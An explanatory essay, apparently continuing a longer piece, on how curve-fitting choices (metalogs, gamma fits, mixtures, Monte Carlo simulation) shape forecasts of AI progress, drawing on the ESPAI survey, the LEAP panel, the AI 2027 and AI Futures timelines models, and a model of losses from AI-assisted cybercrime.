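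A metalog can also fail to be a valid distribution, because some coefficients make Q(p) fall as p rises, and a quantile function can't decrease. With three terms, this happens when |a₃| exceeds about 1.67 times a₂. For 20%, 50% and 80% quantiles, the gap on one side of the median can therefore be at most three times the gap on the other. For quartiles, the limit is 2.4 times. Cotra's forecast of AI company revenue, at $60 billion, $110 billion and $300 billion, has gaps of $50 billion and $190 billion, a ratio of 3.8. No valid three-term metalog in dollars fits this forecast, but one in the logarithm of dollars does.

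*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) uses another curve, the shifted log-logistic, to combine experts' answers. Its quantile function is

Q(p) = m + (s/ξ) [(p/(1 − p))^ξ − 1]

where m is the median, s sets the width and ξ sets the skewness. When the stated probabilities are c, ½ and 1 − c, ξ is the logarithm of the ratio of the upper gap to the lower one, divided by L. Any positive gaps have such a ratio, so the curve can match any three increasing answers of this kind. The cost is that the formula also fixes a limit on one side. For the revenue forecast, ξ is 0.96 and the curve allows no revenue below $42 billion. The log metalog through the same three points gives a 7% chance of revenue below that level. At the other end the two curves nearly agree, with about a 6% chance of revenue above $1 trillion.

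Fitting one of these curves therefore imposes a shape on the tails, even though the curve is flexible in the middle. A log metalog always ends in a power law, with exponent γ = 1/(a₂ + a₃/2) when it has three terms. For the revenue forecast, γ is about 1.2, so the curve has a finite mean and an infinite variance, although a curve with finite variance could also fit Cotra's three numbers.

Mixtures suit a forecaster who has separate scenarios in mind. Suppose someone expects economic growth of 2.5% in 2030, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but sees a 10% chance of a burst of AI progress that would bring growth of 6%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If both parts are normal, the quartiles of this belief are about 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.2%, which look like the quartiles of a single normal distribution. The forecaster's belief implies a 7% chance of growth above 5%, but a normal fitted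 to the quartiles gives 0.3% and a metalog gives 1.2%. Curve-fitting can't recover a scenario that the quartiles don't show, so the interviewer has to ask for the scenario's probability and for quantiles within it.

Other interviewers change the question they ask rather than the curve they fit. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) describes a method of asking experts for example values and how plausible each is, then fitting the density to those answers. It also notes that the common practice is still to pick a family of distributions and minimise the squared gaps between stated and fitted cumulative probabilities. That practice produced the best-known curves of expert opinion about AI.

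### How a stated 90% became 99.98%

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) collected forecasts from AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers, so the years below show how methods differ, not what researchers currently think. Each respondent gave three points on a CDF for each milestone. Half saw fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and gave the probability of reaching the milestone by each. The other half saw probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and gave a number of years for each. Respondents typed their answers into text boxes and never saw a curve.

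Analysts could have reported these answers without fitting a curve, but they needed a probability for every year to combine the two halves of the sample and to compare survey rounds in which "20 years ahead" meant different calendar years. Earlier analysts therefore fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points and averaged the fitted probabilities year by year. Adamczewski found no justification for the gamma in their work and knew of no strong argument for any particular family of distributions.

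A gamma has two adjustable parameters, so it can match any two points but generally not a third. The earlier analysts chose the parameters that minimised the squared error, Σ(pᵢ − F(tᵢ))², where pᵢ is the respondent's probability for date tᵢ and F is the fitted CDF. Most of the fits were acceptable. In roughly the worst 15%, the gamma matched two points closely but missed the third, always the 10% or 90% point, by a wide margin. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of occurring within 150 years, but under the fitted curve the chance was 99.98%, an increase in the odds by a factor of 777.

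For example, suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance within 40 years, 50% within 60 years and 90% within 150 years. A gamma distribution with a shape of about 11.7 passes through the first two points and gives 99.99% at the third, for a squared error of 0.01. A gamma with a shape of about 1.7 passes through the last two points and gives 32% instead of 10% at the first, for a squared error of 0.05. The first curve is the better fit by least squares because the difference between 90% and near-certainty is only ten percentage points.

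Adamczewski recommends minimising the log loss, −Σ[pᵢ ln F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − F(tᵢ))], which heavily penalises unwarranted near-certainty. For the invented respondent, the gamma with the smallest log loss gives roughly 18%, 38% and 93% at the three dates. This removes the extreme odds, but the curve misses all three answers, and its median is about 72 years instead of 60. A better loss function spreads the error more sensibly, but the gamma still has one parameter too few to match all three answers.

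Adamczewski matched the answers exactly by using his own "flexible distributions", which interpolate smoothly between any number of points and can have a limit at either end. The algorithm is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves. He knew of no three-parameter family that could match three arbitrary points, and found by testing that the generalised gamma could not. The shifted log-logistic can, although its built-in limit may fall at an awkward date.

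### What moved the combined forecast

The combined forecast hardly changed after this repair. Replacing squared error with log loss made almost no difference to it, and replacing the gamma with flexible curves made only slightly more. Weibull and generalised gamma curves also had little effect. Adamczewski suggests that most of the original fits were good enough, but says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

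Averaging probabilities hides the errors in the worst fits, which are badly wrong in odds but only about ten percentage points wrong in probability. If 15% of respondents had errors of that size, all in the same direction, the average probability would move by only 1.5 points. One alternative is the geometric mean of odds, which multiplies the n respondents' odds, p/(1 − p), and takes the nth root. If 15% of the fits were wrong by a factor of 777 in the same direction, the combined odds would then be wrong by a factor of 2.7.

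The geometric mean has some appeal because it gives more weight to extreme answers. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, 1% with 10% and 0.1% with 10%. The ordinary mean is nearly the same for both pairs, 5.5% and 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. He couldn't use it in the survey because many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, many fitted curves came indistinguishably close to those values, and a single zero makes the whole result zero. Capping the extreme answers avoids this, but then the cap determines the result. The ordinary mean behaved roughly like a geometric mean that treats every forecast below 10% as 10% and every forecast above 90% as 90%.

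An analyst can also average horizontally, taking the mean of the years at which respondents reach a given probability. This mean is useless here because a few respondents gave enormous numbers of years. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds a similar problem in expert judgement data from several fields. Errors in point forecasts appear to have very heavy tails, and in simulations with such tails the average may never converge as more forecasts are added.

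Horizontal averaging can work for better-behaved answers but produces a different kind of curve. In the mixture example, two forecasters expect scores of 40% and 80%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. If both distributions are normal, averaging their probabilities gives the two-humped mixture, with an 80% interval from 32% to 88%. Averaging their quantiles gives a single bell curve centred at 60%, with an 80% interval from 47% to 73%. This interval is narrower because quantile averaging removes the forecasters' disagreement, which the mixture keeps as part of the uncertainty. Tests in different fields have given conflicting results on which method predicts better.

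Adamczewski took the median of the respondents' probabilities in each year. He chose this method partly because taking the median of the years in which respondents reach each probability gives the same curve. He suspected that this was a theorem, and it does hold for an odd number of continuous, strictly rising curves. A respondent's probability in year t is at most p exactly when that respondent reaches p in year t or later, so a majority satisfies one condition exactly when it satisfies the other.

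His preferred curve also pools two versions of the main question. One was about when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other was about when they would do so for every *occupation*. The table gives the years in which each combined curve reaches 20%, 50% and 80%.

| Combined curve | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks; gamma fits; mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
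| Occupations; gamma fits; mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions; flexible fits; median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The last row changes three things at once, so the table can't show how much each contributed. In separate comparisons, Adamczewski rates the effect of median aggregation as high and that of flexible fitting as minimal. But he is highly confident that flexible fitting is an improvement, and has very low confidence that median aggregation is.

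The mean and the median differ because the answers are skewed. For occupations in 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones, which pulled the mean far above the median. For 2500, most respondents gave probabilities close to 100%, and a minority gave lower ones, which pulled the mean below the median. The median curve therefore starts lower, rises faster and ends higher than the mean curve. It looks more confident partly because it leaves out the minority on each side. An analyst has reason to use it to represent the median respondent's view, but not to make a forecast that allows for the minority being right.

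The wording of the question mattered even more. The survey's own methods gave a median year of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The questions differed in two other ways, but these seem too slight to justify a gap of 69 years. The tasks version told respondents to assume no major disruption to science, and the occupations version came after questions about particular jobs.

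Asking for probabilities instead of years also produced later forecasts. On the tasks question, respondents who gave years put a 50% chance at a median of 20 years, while those who gave probabilities had a median of 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. For the job of retail salesperson, respondents asked about 2043 gave a median probability of 50%, but about 85% of those asked for the year with a 50% chance named 2043 or earlier.

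This effect may depend on the subject. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) used the same two formats in May 2024 to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience. They fitted a continuous distribution to each respondent's answers and found no significant difference in the median forecast between the formats. However, the researchers' raw answers differed for later dates. Those asked for probabilities gave a median of 70% by 2100, while those asked for years gave 2100 as the median date for 90%. Respondents asked for years could not answer "never", which may have made their dates too early.

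A single median year quoted from ESPAI therefore depends mostly on which question was chosen. Adamczewski checked 20 papers that cited the 2023 results. Seven gave at least one of the two headline forecasts. Six of those gave only the earlier one, for tasks, and one gave both. He recommends reporting two points on the combined curve together with the spread of opinion. His curve reaches 20% in 2048, when the middle half of respondents ranged from 1% to 60%, and 80% in 2103, when they ranged from 25% to 100%. Earlier charts instead showed a 95% bootstrap interval around the mean curve, which measures only sampling error and is narrow because the sample is large. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

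### Three quartiles from each expert

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) also fits two-parameter curves to three answers, in its case the quartiles. Murphy and colleagues fit a beta distribution when the quantity has both a lower and an upper limit, and a gamma when it has only one. They minimise squared errors in the quantile function, which measures each error in the quantity's own units, such as dollars or percentage points, rather than in probability.

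This choice avoids one fault of the older ESPAI fits, which could turn a 90% date into a near-certain one. That is a small miss in probability but can be a miss of many decades in time. The curves still can't match every set of quartiles. For private investment in AI in 2030, the panel's median answers for the three quartiles were $175 billion, $260 billion and $400 billion. A gamma with a shape of 3 and the same median has quartiles of $168 billion and $381 billion, a tolerable fit. Quartiles also make a large misfit inside the stated range less likely, because no answer lies far out in a tail. However, the fitted family alone determines the outer half of the distribution, where Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable.

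They then pool the individual curves into a weighted mixture and split its variance into each forecaster's own uncertainty and disagreement between forecasters. Across all questions that allowed experts to express uncertainty, the forecasters' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%.

The shares of variance within and between forecasters vary with the subject and the date. For the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist, the standard deviation of the pool grows from 5.7 points for 2025 to 13 for 2027 and 22 for 2030, while the within-forecaster share of the variance falls from 65% to 53%. Multiplying the variances by these shares shows that the variance within forecasters grows about twelvefold between 2025 and 2030, and the variance between them about twentyfold, so disagreement grows faster than individual uncertainty. For the share of new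 drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs, disagreement makes up 59% of the variance in 2030 and 52% in 2040.

If much of the spread in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, they would probably gain from comparing reasons, since they can't all be right about the mean. A spread that comes mostly from each expert's own uncertainty suggests that nobody knows how to predict the quantity. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they hold different beliefs about what highly capable systems would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

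The pool describes a panel's opinions but isn't necessarily its best forecast. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a mixture of well-calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated. When each forecaster's interval already has the right width, the mixture is too wide because it adds the disagreement between forecasters to that width.

### One set of quartiles, five curves

This example shows how much of such a forecast comes from the choice of distribution family. Suppose an expert gives quartiles of 50%, 60% and 70% for next year's best score on a test. Each curve in the table passes exactly through all three. A three-term metalog becomes a logistic when the quartiles are symmetric, and the Cauchy is a Student t with 1 degree of freedom.

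| Curve | Score of 55–65% | Above 75% | Above 85% | Above 94% | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25% | 13% | 0 | 0 | 11.5 |
| Normal | 26% | 16% | 4.6% | 1.1% | 14.8 |
| Logistic | 27% | 16% | 6.0% | 2.3% | 16.5 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 27% | 17% | 7.6% | 4% | 22.6 |
| Cauchy | 30% | 19% | 12% | 9% | none |

The choice of curve hardly matters in the middle of the distribution. Every curve gives a 25% to 30% chance of a score between 55% and 65%, and an expert asked twice might well give answers that differ by more than that. The chances of a score above 75%, just outside the quartiles, are still within about six percentage points of one another, but the chances of a score above 94% range from zero to nearly one in eleven. LEAP's method would fit a beta distribution to these quartiles, because a score can't exceed 100%. The closest beta misses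 the quartiles slightly and gives a chance of less than 0.1% above 94%, well below the normal distribution's figure.

Almost any sensible family of distributions therefore works for estimating the median score, an interval close to the quartiles, or the combined median of a large panel. But the estimated chance of an extreme score depends on which family is chosen, and the expert never made that assumption.

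LEAP's split of the variance also depends on the fitted family, as the last column shows. Suppose that the experts' means have a variance of 220 squared points, and that every expert's quartiles lie 10 points either side of the median. With normal curves, each expert's own variance is also about 220, so half of the total variance is within forecasters. The uniform lowers that share to 38% and the Student t raises it to 70%, with the experts' answers unchanged. With Cauchy curves the share can't be calculated, because their variance isn't finite. A beta on a bounded scale limits how much the variance can change, which makes LEAP's figures steadier than this range suggests, but an even split between experts' own uncertainty and disagreement among them still depends partly on the fitted family.

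Variance is especially sensitive to tails because it squares distances from the mean. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement* (2024) describes more general measures of uncertainty and disagreement based on scoring rules. Uncertainty is the score that forecasters expect for their own forecasts, and disagreement is the extra loss they would expect from reporting someone else's. An analyst can choose a scoring rule based on absolute distances, which gives the tails less weight.

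Another remedy is to ask for more quantiles. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) fits a normal, a Student t with 5 degrees of freedom and a Cauchy to the same median and quartiles, then adds the expert's 10% and 90% quantiles to help tell them apart. In the test-score example, the Cauchy would put the 90% quantile at 91%, which few experts would accept after giving an upper quartile of 70%. But the 90% quantile would be 79% under the normal, 80% under the logistic and 81% under the Student t, and an expert who rounds to the nearest five would answer 80% for all three. Their 95% quantiles are easier to distinguish, at 84%, 87% and 91% respectively.

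If a decision depends on whether the score exceeds 94%, the interviewer should ask the expert for that probability directly. These three curves give about 1%, 2% and 4%. Few people can reliably distinguish chances that small, but the number would at least come from the expert rather than from the choice of curve.

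## Simulating the forecast from uncertain parts

Someone who names a year for the full automation of coding is combining several judgements: how capable an AI system would have to be, how fast AI is improving, and whether that pace will last. A third approach treats these judgements separately. The forecaster gives each one its own distribution and specifies how they combine, and a computer calculates the resulting distribution for the year.

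One argument for this approach is that evidence often exists for the parts but not for the whole. METR has measured how fast time horizons double, but nobody has data on when a system that doesn't exist yet will arrive. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) simulates losses from AI-assisted cybercrime and argues that publishing a number for every part also lets experts see exactly where they differ. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) argues that people struggle to weigh many considerations at once without a quantitative framework.

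The drawback is that the simulation treats anything without its own distribution as certain. This often includes the formula that combines the parts.

### Monte Carlo simulation

The usual way to do the calculation is Monte Carlo simulation, which has five steps.

1. Write a formula that turns the inputs into the quantity of interest.
2. Give each input a distribution, usually by fitting a family to a stated interval. For a lognormal with an 80% interval from L to U, μ = (ln L + ln U)/2 and σ = ln(U/L)/2.563.
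3. Decide how the inputs move together.
4. Draw one random value for each input and put the values through the formula.
5. Repeat thousands of times and sort the results. The middle result estimates the median, and the results a tenth of the way in from each end give the 80% interval.

The number of runs is rarely the main source of error in a simulated forecast. With 5,000 runs, the share of results that fall below the true median has a standard error of only 0.7 percentage points. More runs would shrink that error, but they wouldn't correct a bad input or a bad formula.

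Step 3 can matter more than the choice of any distribution family. Suppose a loss is the product of four lognormal factors, and the forecaster's 80% interval for each factor extends a factor of 3 either side of its median. If the factors are independent, their errors partly cancel, and the 80% interval for the loss extends a factor of 9 either side of its median. If the logarithms of every pair of factors have a correlation of 0.5, it extends a factor of 32. With perfect correlation, it extends a factor of 81. Multiplying the four lower limits together, and then the four upper limits, also gives a factor of 81, so a forecaster who does this instead of running the simulation implicitly assumes perfect correlation.

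Correlated draws are easy to produce. If c and e₁ to e₄ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, then zᵢ = √ρ c + √(1 − ρ) eᵢ gives every pair of zᵢ a correlation of ρ, and exp(μᵢ + σᵢzᵢ) converts each zᵢ into a lognormal draw. Choosing ρ is harder, because interviewers seldom ask about it and there is rarely enough data to estimate it.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. Its supporting forecast, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimated when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times faster. The definition also requires that the company can run 30 copies of the system per human engineer on 5% of its computing power.

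The simpler of their two models extends METR's trend. It uses the time horizon at 80% success, which is several times shorter than the 50% horizon, and counts a year as 2,000 working hours. The brackets below contain 80% intervals.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in early 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | Fixed |
| Horizon that a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 to 4,000 hours) | Lognormal |
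| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Lognormal |
| Chance that doubling times stay constant, shorten or lengthen | 45%, 45%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 10% | Three scenarios |
| Change from one doubling time to the next, if not constant | 10% | 10% | Fixed |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Lognormal |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Lognormal |

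Each run draws a required horizon and counts the doublings needed to reach it from 15 minutes. Lifland's central value of 10 years takes 16.3 doublings, or 73 months if each takes 4.5 months. Jurkovic's 1.5 months takes 10 doublings, or 45 months. The run then adds the time for AI to become fast and cheap, subtracts the internal lead, and shortens the total because better AI speeds up AI research. Both forecasters' simulations gave a median of 2027, with 80% intervals of 2025 to 2039 for Lifland and 2025 to 2033 for Jurkovic.

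Their other model, which Lifland trusted more, begins with the date when AI systems reach the level of the best humans on RE-Bench. It then adds the time needed to cross seven gaps between that test and real work, such as handling large codebases or working without feedback. Lifland and Jurkovic sampled the gaps with a positive correlation because they thought that if one ability is hard to achieve, the others probably will be too.

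These gaps show why simulation is better than adding up best guesses. Six of the seven have lognormal distributions, and Lifland's medians for those six add up to about 24.5 months. These distributions have long upper tails, so their means add up to 68 months. The median of the total is longer than 24.5 months unless the gaps are perfectly correlated, because one very long gap can outweigh several short ones. Lifland's median forecast from this model was 2028, Jurkovic's was 2027, and three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch had a median of 2032.

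The forecasters used these simulation results to inform their final forecasts, which also relied on judgement. To allow for factors outside the models, Lifland moved his median to 2030 and Jurkovic moved his to 2028.

### Two fixed numbers and a curve

In June 2025 a computational physicist who had worked through the model's code published a long critique. Its most important complaint was about the two fixed numbers in the table. Every run started from a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR's estimate of it has wide error bars. When doublings sped up, each took exactly 10% less time than the one before, although little evidence supported that figure and the result depended heavily on it.

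The 10% matters because of the curve it creates. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a share a, then n doublings take

T × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

months. As n grows, this approaches a limit of T/a. With T = 4.5 and a = 10%, infinitely many doublings take 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. It does so whatever the starting horizon is and however long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. The table gives the months needed to reach three required horizons, namely Lifland's central value and the two ends of his 80% interval, before any speed-up from AI research.

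| Shortening per doubling | 1 month required | 10 years required | 1,200 years required |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 73 | 104 |
| 5% | 34 | 51 | 63 |
| 10% | 28 | 37 | 41 |
| 15% | 23 | 28 | 29 |

The top of Lifland's interval for the required horizon is 14,400 times the bottom. If doubling times are constant, that range spreads the arrival date over 62 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it spreads the date over only 13 months. The shortening makes the date much less sensitive to Lifland's uncertainty about the horizon, which a reader who saw only the input interval would not notice.

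The critique also includes six curves, each of which arguably fits METR's eleven data points if the forecaster has a reason to discount some of the points. The curves' arrival times for the superhuman coder range from less than a year away to never. A simulation that samples the inputs of one or two curves can't represent that range.

Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the critique had found real mistakes, and they paid its author a $500 bounty. They agreed to drop one argument for accelerating growth and conceded that a widely shared graph did not closely represent the model's typical output. They did not change their position on the main issues. They said that forecasters have to include influences for which no data exist, because leaving them out is also an assumption. They considered accelerating growth plausible because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks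 is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They also argued that publishing the least bad model available was worthwhile because others could then criticise it.

The critique had also pointed out that the simulation's date for RE-Bench came from the forecasters' own intervals rather than the curve they had fitted to past scores. Lifland defended such adjustments but agreed that the write-up should have made them clear. His defence is reasonable for a forecast based on judgement, but the charts of past scores made the simulation look better supported by data than it was.

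### How much error bars change

Lifland and Jurkovic report a test of the main complaint. In May 2025, before the critique appeared, Lifland had revised both models and measured how far each change moved the median. Replacing the 10% figure with a distribution moved the median by only one month. Adding uncertainty about the share of AI progress that comes from software moved the simpler model's median by three months. The largest change, 13 months, came from a new formula for diminishing returns, in which each doubling of total research effort yields the same amount of progress. These estimates are accurate to a month or two and don't add up exactly. Together, the revisions moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the top of its 80% interval from 2039 to 2052.

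So leaving out the error bars had little effect on the median. It could distort the interval more, since a forecaster who allows for 5% and 15% as well as 10% gets more early dates and more late ones. The greater weakness was in the formula, which adding distributions to the inputs would not have fixed.

A programming error supports the same conclusion. The model interpolated between two assumed multipliers on research speed, 1.1 for existing AI and 8.5 for a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic meant to interpolate the gain above 1, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code interpolated the multiplier itself, which gives 3.06. This error moved the median by about nine months. It also explains the critique's finding that the model implied AI research in 2022 had run at about 0.6 of its unassisted speed. The code's multiplier shrinks by a constant factor as one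 goes back in time, so it eventually falls below 1, which the intended formula prevents.

### Replacing the lognormal

Another exchange concerned the family for the doubling time. A commenter argued that a lognormal greatly exaggerates the chance of very short doubling times and proposed an inverse Gaussian with the same mean and variance. The inverse Gaussian describes how long a randomly fluctuating process with a steady drift takes to reach a fixed level, which makes it a natural choice for the time a noisy, growing quantity needs to double. Its density is

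f(x) = √(λ/(2πx³)) exp(−λ(x − m)²/(2m²x))

where m is the mean and m³/λ is the variance. Lifland asked how much the change would matter, since the two curves looked very similar when plotted. The model had two doubling times, the one for March 2025 and a much less certain one for the moment when AI matched the best humans on RE-Bench. The calculation below uses both.

| Doubling time | Family | Median | Chance of less than 1 month |
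|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (80% interval 2.5 to 9 months) | Lognormal | 4.74 months | 0.09% |
| | Inverse Gaussian | 4.72 months | 0.03% |
| At RE-Bench level (80% interval 0.5 to 18 months) | Lognormal | 3.0 months | 22% |
| | Inverse Gaussian | 2.1 months | 29% |

The commenter was right about the extreme values for the March 2025 doubling time, but they are too rare to affect the forecast. The difference in medians brings the arrival date forward by less than half a month over 16 doublings of constant length. For the wider interval, the new family has the opposite effect to what the commenter first expected, because it makes short doubling times more likely. That stage of the model needs about five doublings at Lifland's central values, so the new family would bring the date forward by four or five months.

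The commenter then made a better version of the objection, blaming the width of the second interval. A lognormal from 0.5 to 18 months has a median of 3 months but a mean of 8, so widening the interval on both sides produces many very fast runs even though it increases the average doubling time. Forecasters often widen an interval to be cautious, but when the formula turns short doubling times into early arrival dates, the wider interval can make the forecast look bolder.

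### The AI Futures Model and its updates

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 model. The new model still starts from METR's trend, but it ties time horizons to effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software. Effective compute grows with hardware, human labour and AI assistance with research. The main milestone is now the Automated Coder, an AI system that could replace a company's entire coding staff.

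To compare the models, the group set every input to its median and calculated when a superhuman coder would arrive. The old model gave January 2027 with accelerating growth and September 2028 with constant doubling times. The new one gave December 2031, about five years after the earlier of those dates. Roughly three of the five years came from changes to the formula. About two of those three came from a smaller effect of AI on research before full automation, partly because the new model corrected the programming error, and the other came from treating computing power for experiments as a limit on research. The remaining two years came from changes to the inputs, about one from slower projected growth in hardware and staff and one from revised estimates of other inputs.

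The table compares the sizes of the shifts. The last row is for the date of the Automated Coder, using Kokotajlo's inputs, and the other rows are for the superhuman coder in the simpler AI 2027 model.

| Change | Shift in the central date |
|---|---|
| Inverse Gaussian for the March 2025 doubling time | Less than half a month earlier |
| Distribution for the 10% shortening | 1 month later |
| Distribution for software's share of progress | 3 months later |
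| Diminishing returns to research effort | 13 months later |
| December 2025 model in place of the old one | 3¼ to 5 years later |
| Constant doubling times in place of accelerating growth, in the December 2025 model | 5 years later |

The shape of the growth curve matters much more than the choice of distribution family for an input, but its effect depends on the other inputs. With the more recent doubling time of about four months, Kokotajlo's constant-doubling forecast moved from 2034 back to 2030.

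A simulation also has more than one "central" date. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says several newspapers exaggerated the change in the forecast by comparing the old forecast's most likely year with the new model's output at median inputs. The simpler AI 2027 model alone had a most likely year of 2026 and a simulated median of August 2027, while its outputs at median inputs were January 2027 and September 2028. Setting every input to its median doesn't generally give the median output, especially when the runs are split between different growth curves.

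Correlation has a larger role in the new model. The AI Futures Project specified that if AI improves quickly at coding, it also tends to improve quickly at choosing research directions. Progress after the automation of research accelerates at least as sharply as it did in the old model in 17% of all runs, and in 35% of runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Early arrival is therefore associated with rapid progress afterwards, partly because of the correlation the group specified. Kokotajlo isn't sure that the association runs in this direction. He suggests that if a superhuman coder arrives late, companies will by then have accumulated so much computing power that progress could be extremely fast.

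The group's own forecasts again differed from the model's output. Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90% quantile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the distribution on both sides.

The 2026 updates moved the dates earlier again. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two alternatives to time horizon as a measure of how close AI is to automating coding. One is the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. They run the model with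 each measure and combine the results in a weighted mixture.

The uplift method has a version simple enough to work through by hand. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, assumed that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. But current uplift is very uncertain. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly its lower bound, and starting there would delay the date by almost two years.

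Kokotajlo was struck that all three measures gave almost the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because he chose the inputs for all three himself and they share the rest of the model, so an error there would shift all three dates together. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their existing views. It also describes another omission from the formula, the time needed to retrain models after each software improvement. Leaving this out had made very rapid progress after automation look too likely. Halstead found the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 too confident and lowered it to 60%.

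The largest revision of 2026 followed from evidence about a single input, AI's effect on the pace of research. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cited METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. All of them now expect that a system able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. The December 2025 model had pushed the dates back mainly because it assumed AI had a smaller effect on research. But METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, so the new dates depend heavily on a quantity that is still poorly known.

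### Losses from AI-assisted cybercrime

Murray and colleagues apply the same method to the size of a harm. They model nine types of cyberattack, and for each one the expected annual loss is a product:

loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of success at each step, each conditional on success in the step before. Every factor can depend on the capability of the attackers' AI tools, measured by the hardest task the AI can complete on one of two cybersecurity tests. The simulation can therefore compare losses without AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with AI that completes every task on the tests.

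No data link a test score to the number of attackers, so the estimates come from experts. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). For each factor and each level of AI capability, each expert gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay between those limits. Letting experts state their own confidence, instead of fixing it at 80% or 90%, is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop led by experienced forecasters and gave a second, final set.

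A pilot in March 2025 used this approach to link one test to one factor. In the full version, a single attack type has ten factors and five levels of capability, so each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates in each round. The nine experts therefore covered only one attack type, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues prompted the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

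Murray and colleagues fitted a beta distribution to each probability and a PERT distribution to each quantity, such as the number of attackers. A PERT is a beta stretched to run from a lower limit a to an upper limit b, with a peak at m and a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6. They used the expert's best guess as the peak, because research on elicitation suggests that people tend to report the most likely value. They then adjusted a and b to match the stated interval. The result can be lopsided, but it gives no probability to anything above b, which is questionable for damage per attack because they expect it to have a heavy tail.

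The simulation captures correlation between factors by picking one expert at random for each run and drawing every factor from that expert's distributions. If that expert expects AI to help attackers in every way, all the factors in the run reflect that view. The effect can be large. Suppose one expert thinks AI will triple all four factors and another thinks it will change none of them. Drawing all four factors from the same expert multiplies their product by either 81 or 1, with a mean of 41. Drawing each factor from a separately chosen random expert gives a mean of only 16. The procedure still leaves out some correlation, because only the shared level of AI capability links an expert's errors on different factors within a run.

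The human experts' intervals varied in both width and quality. Experts who knew how reliable they were would tend to give wider intervals when they were far from the group's average. Murray and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between interval width and distance from the average for each expert, and found values from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew with the AI's capability. In the combined distribution for ransomware losses, the upper tail is so long that the mean lies above the 75% quantile.

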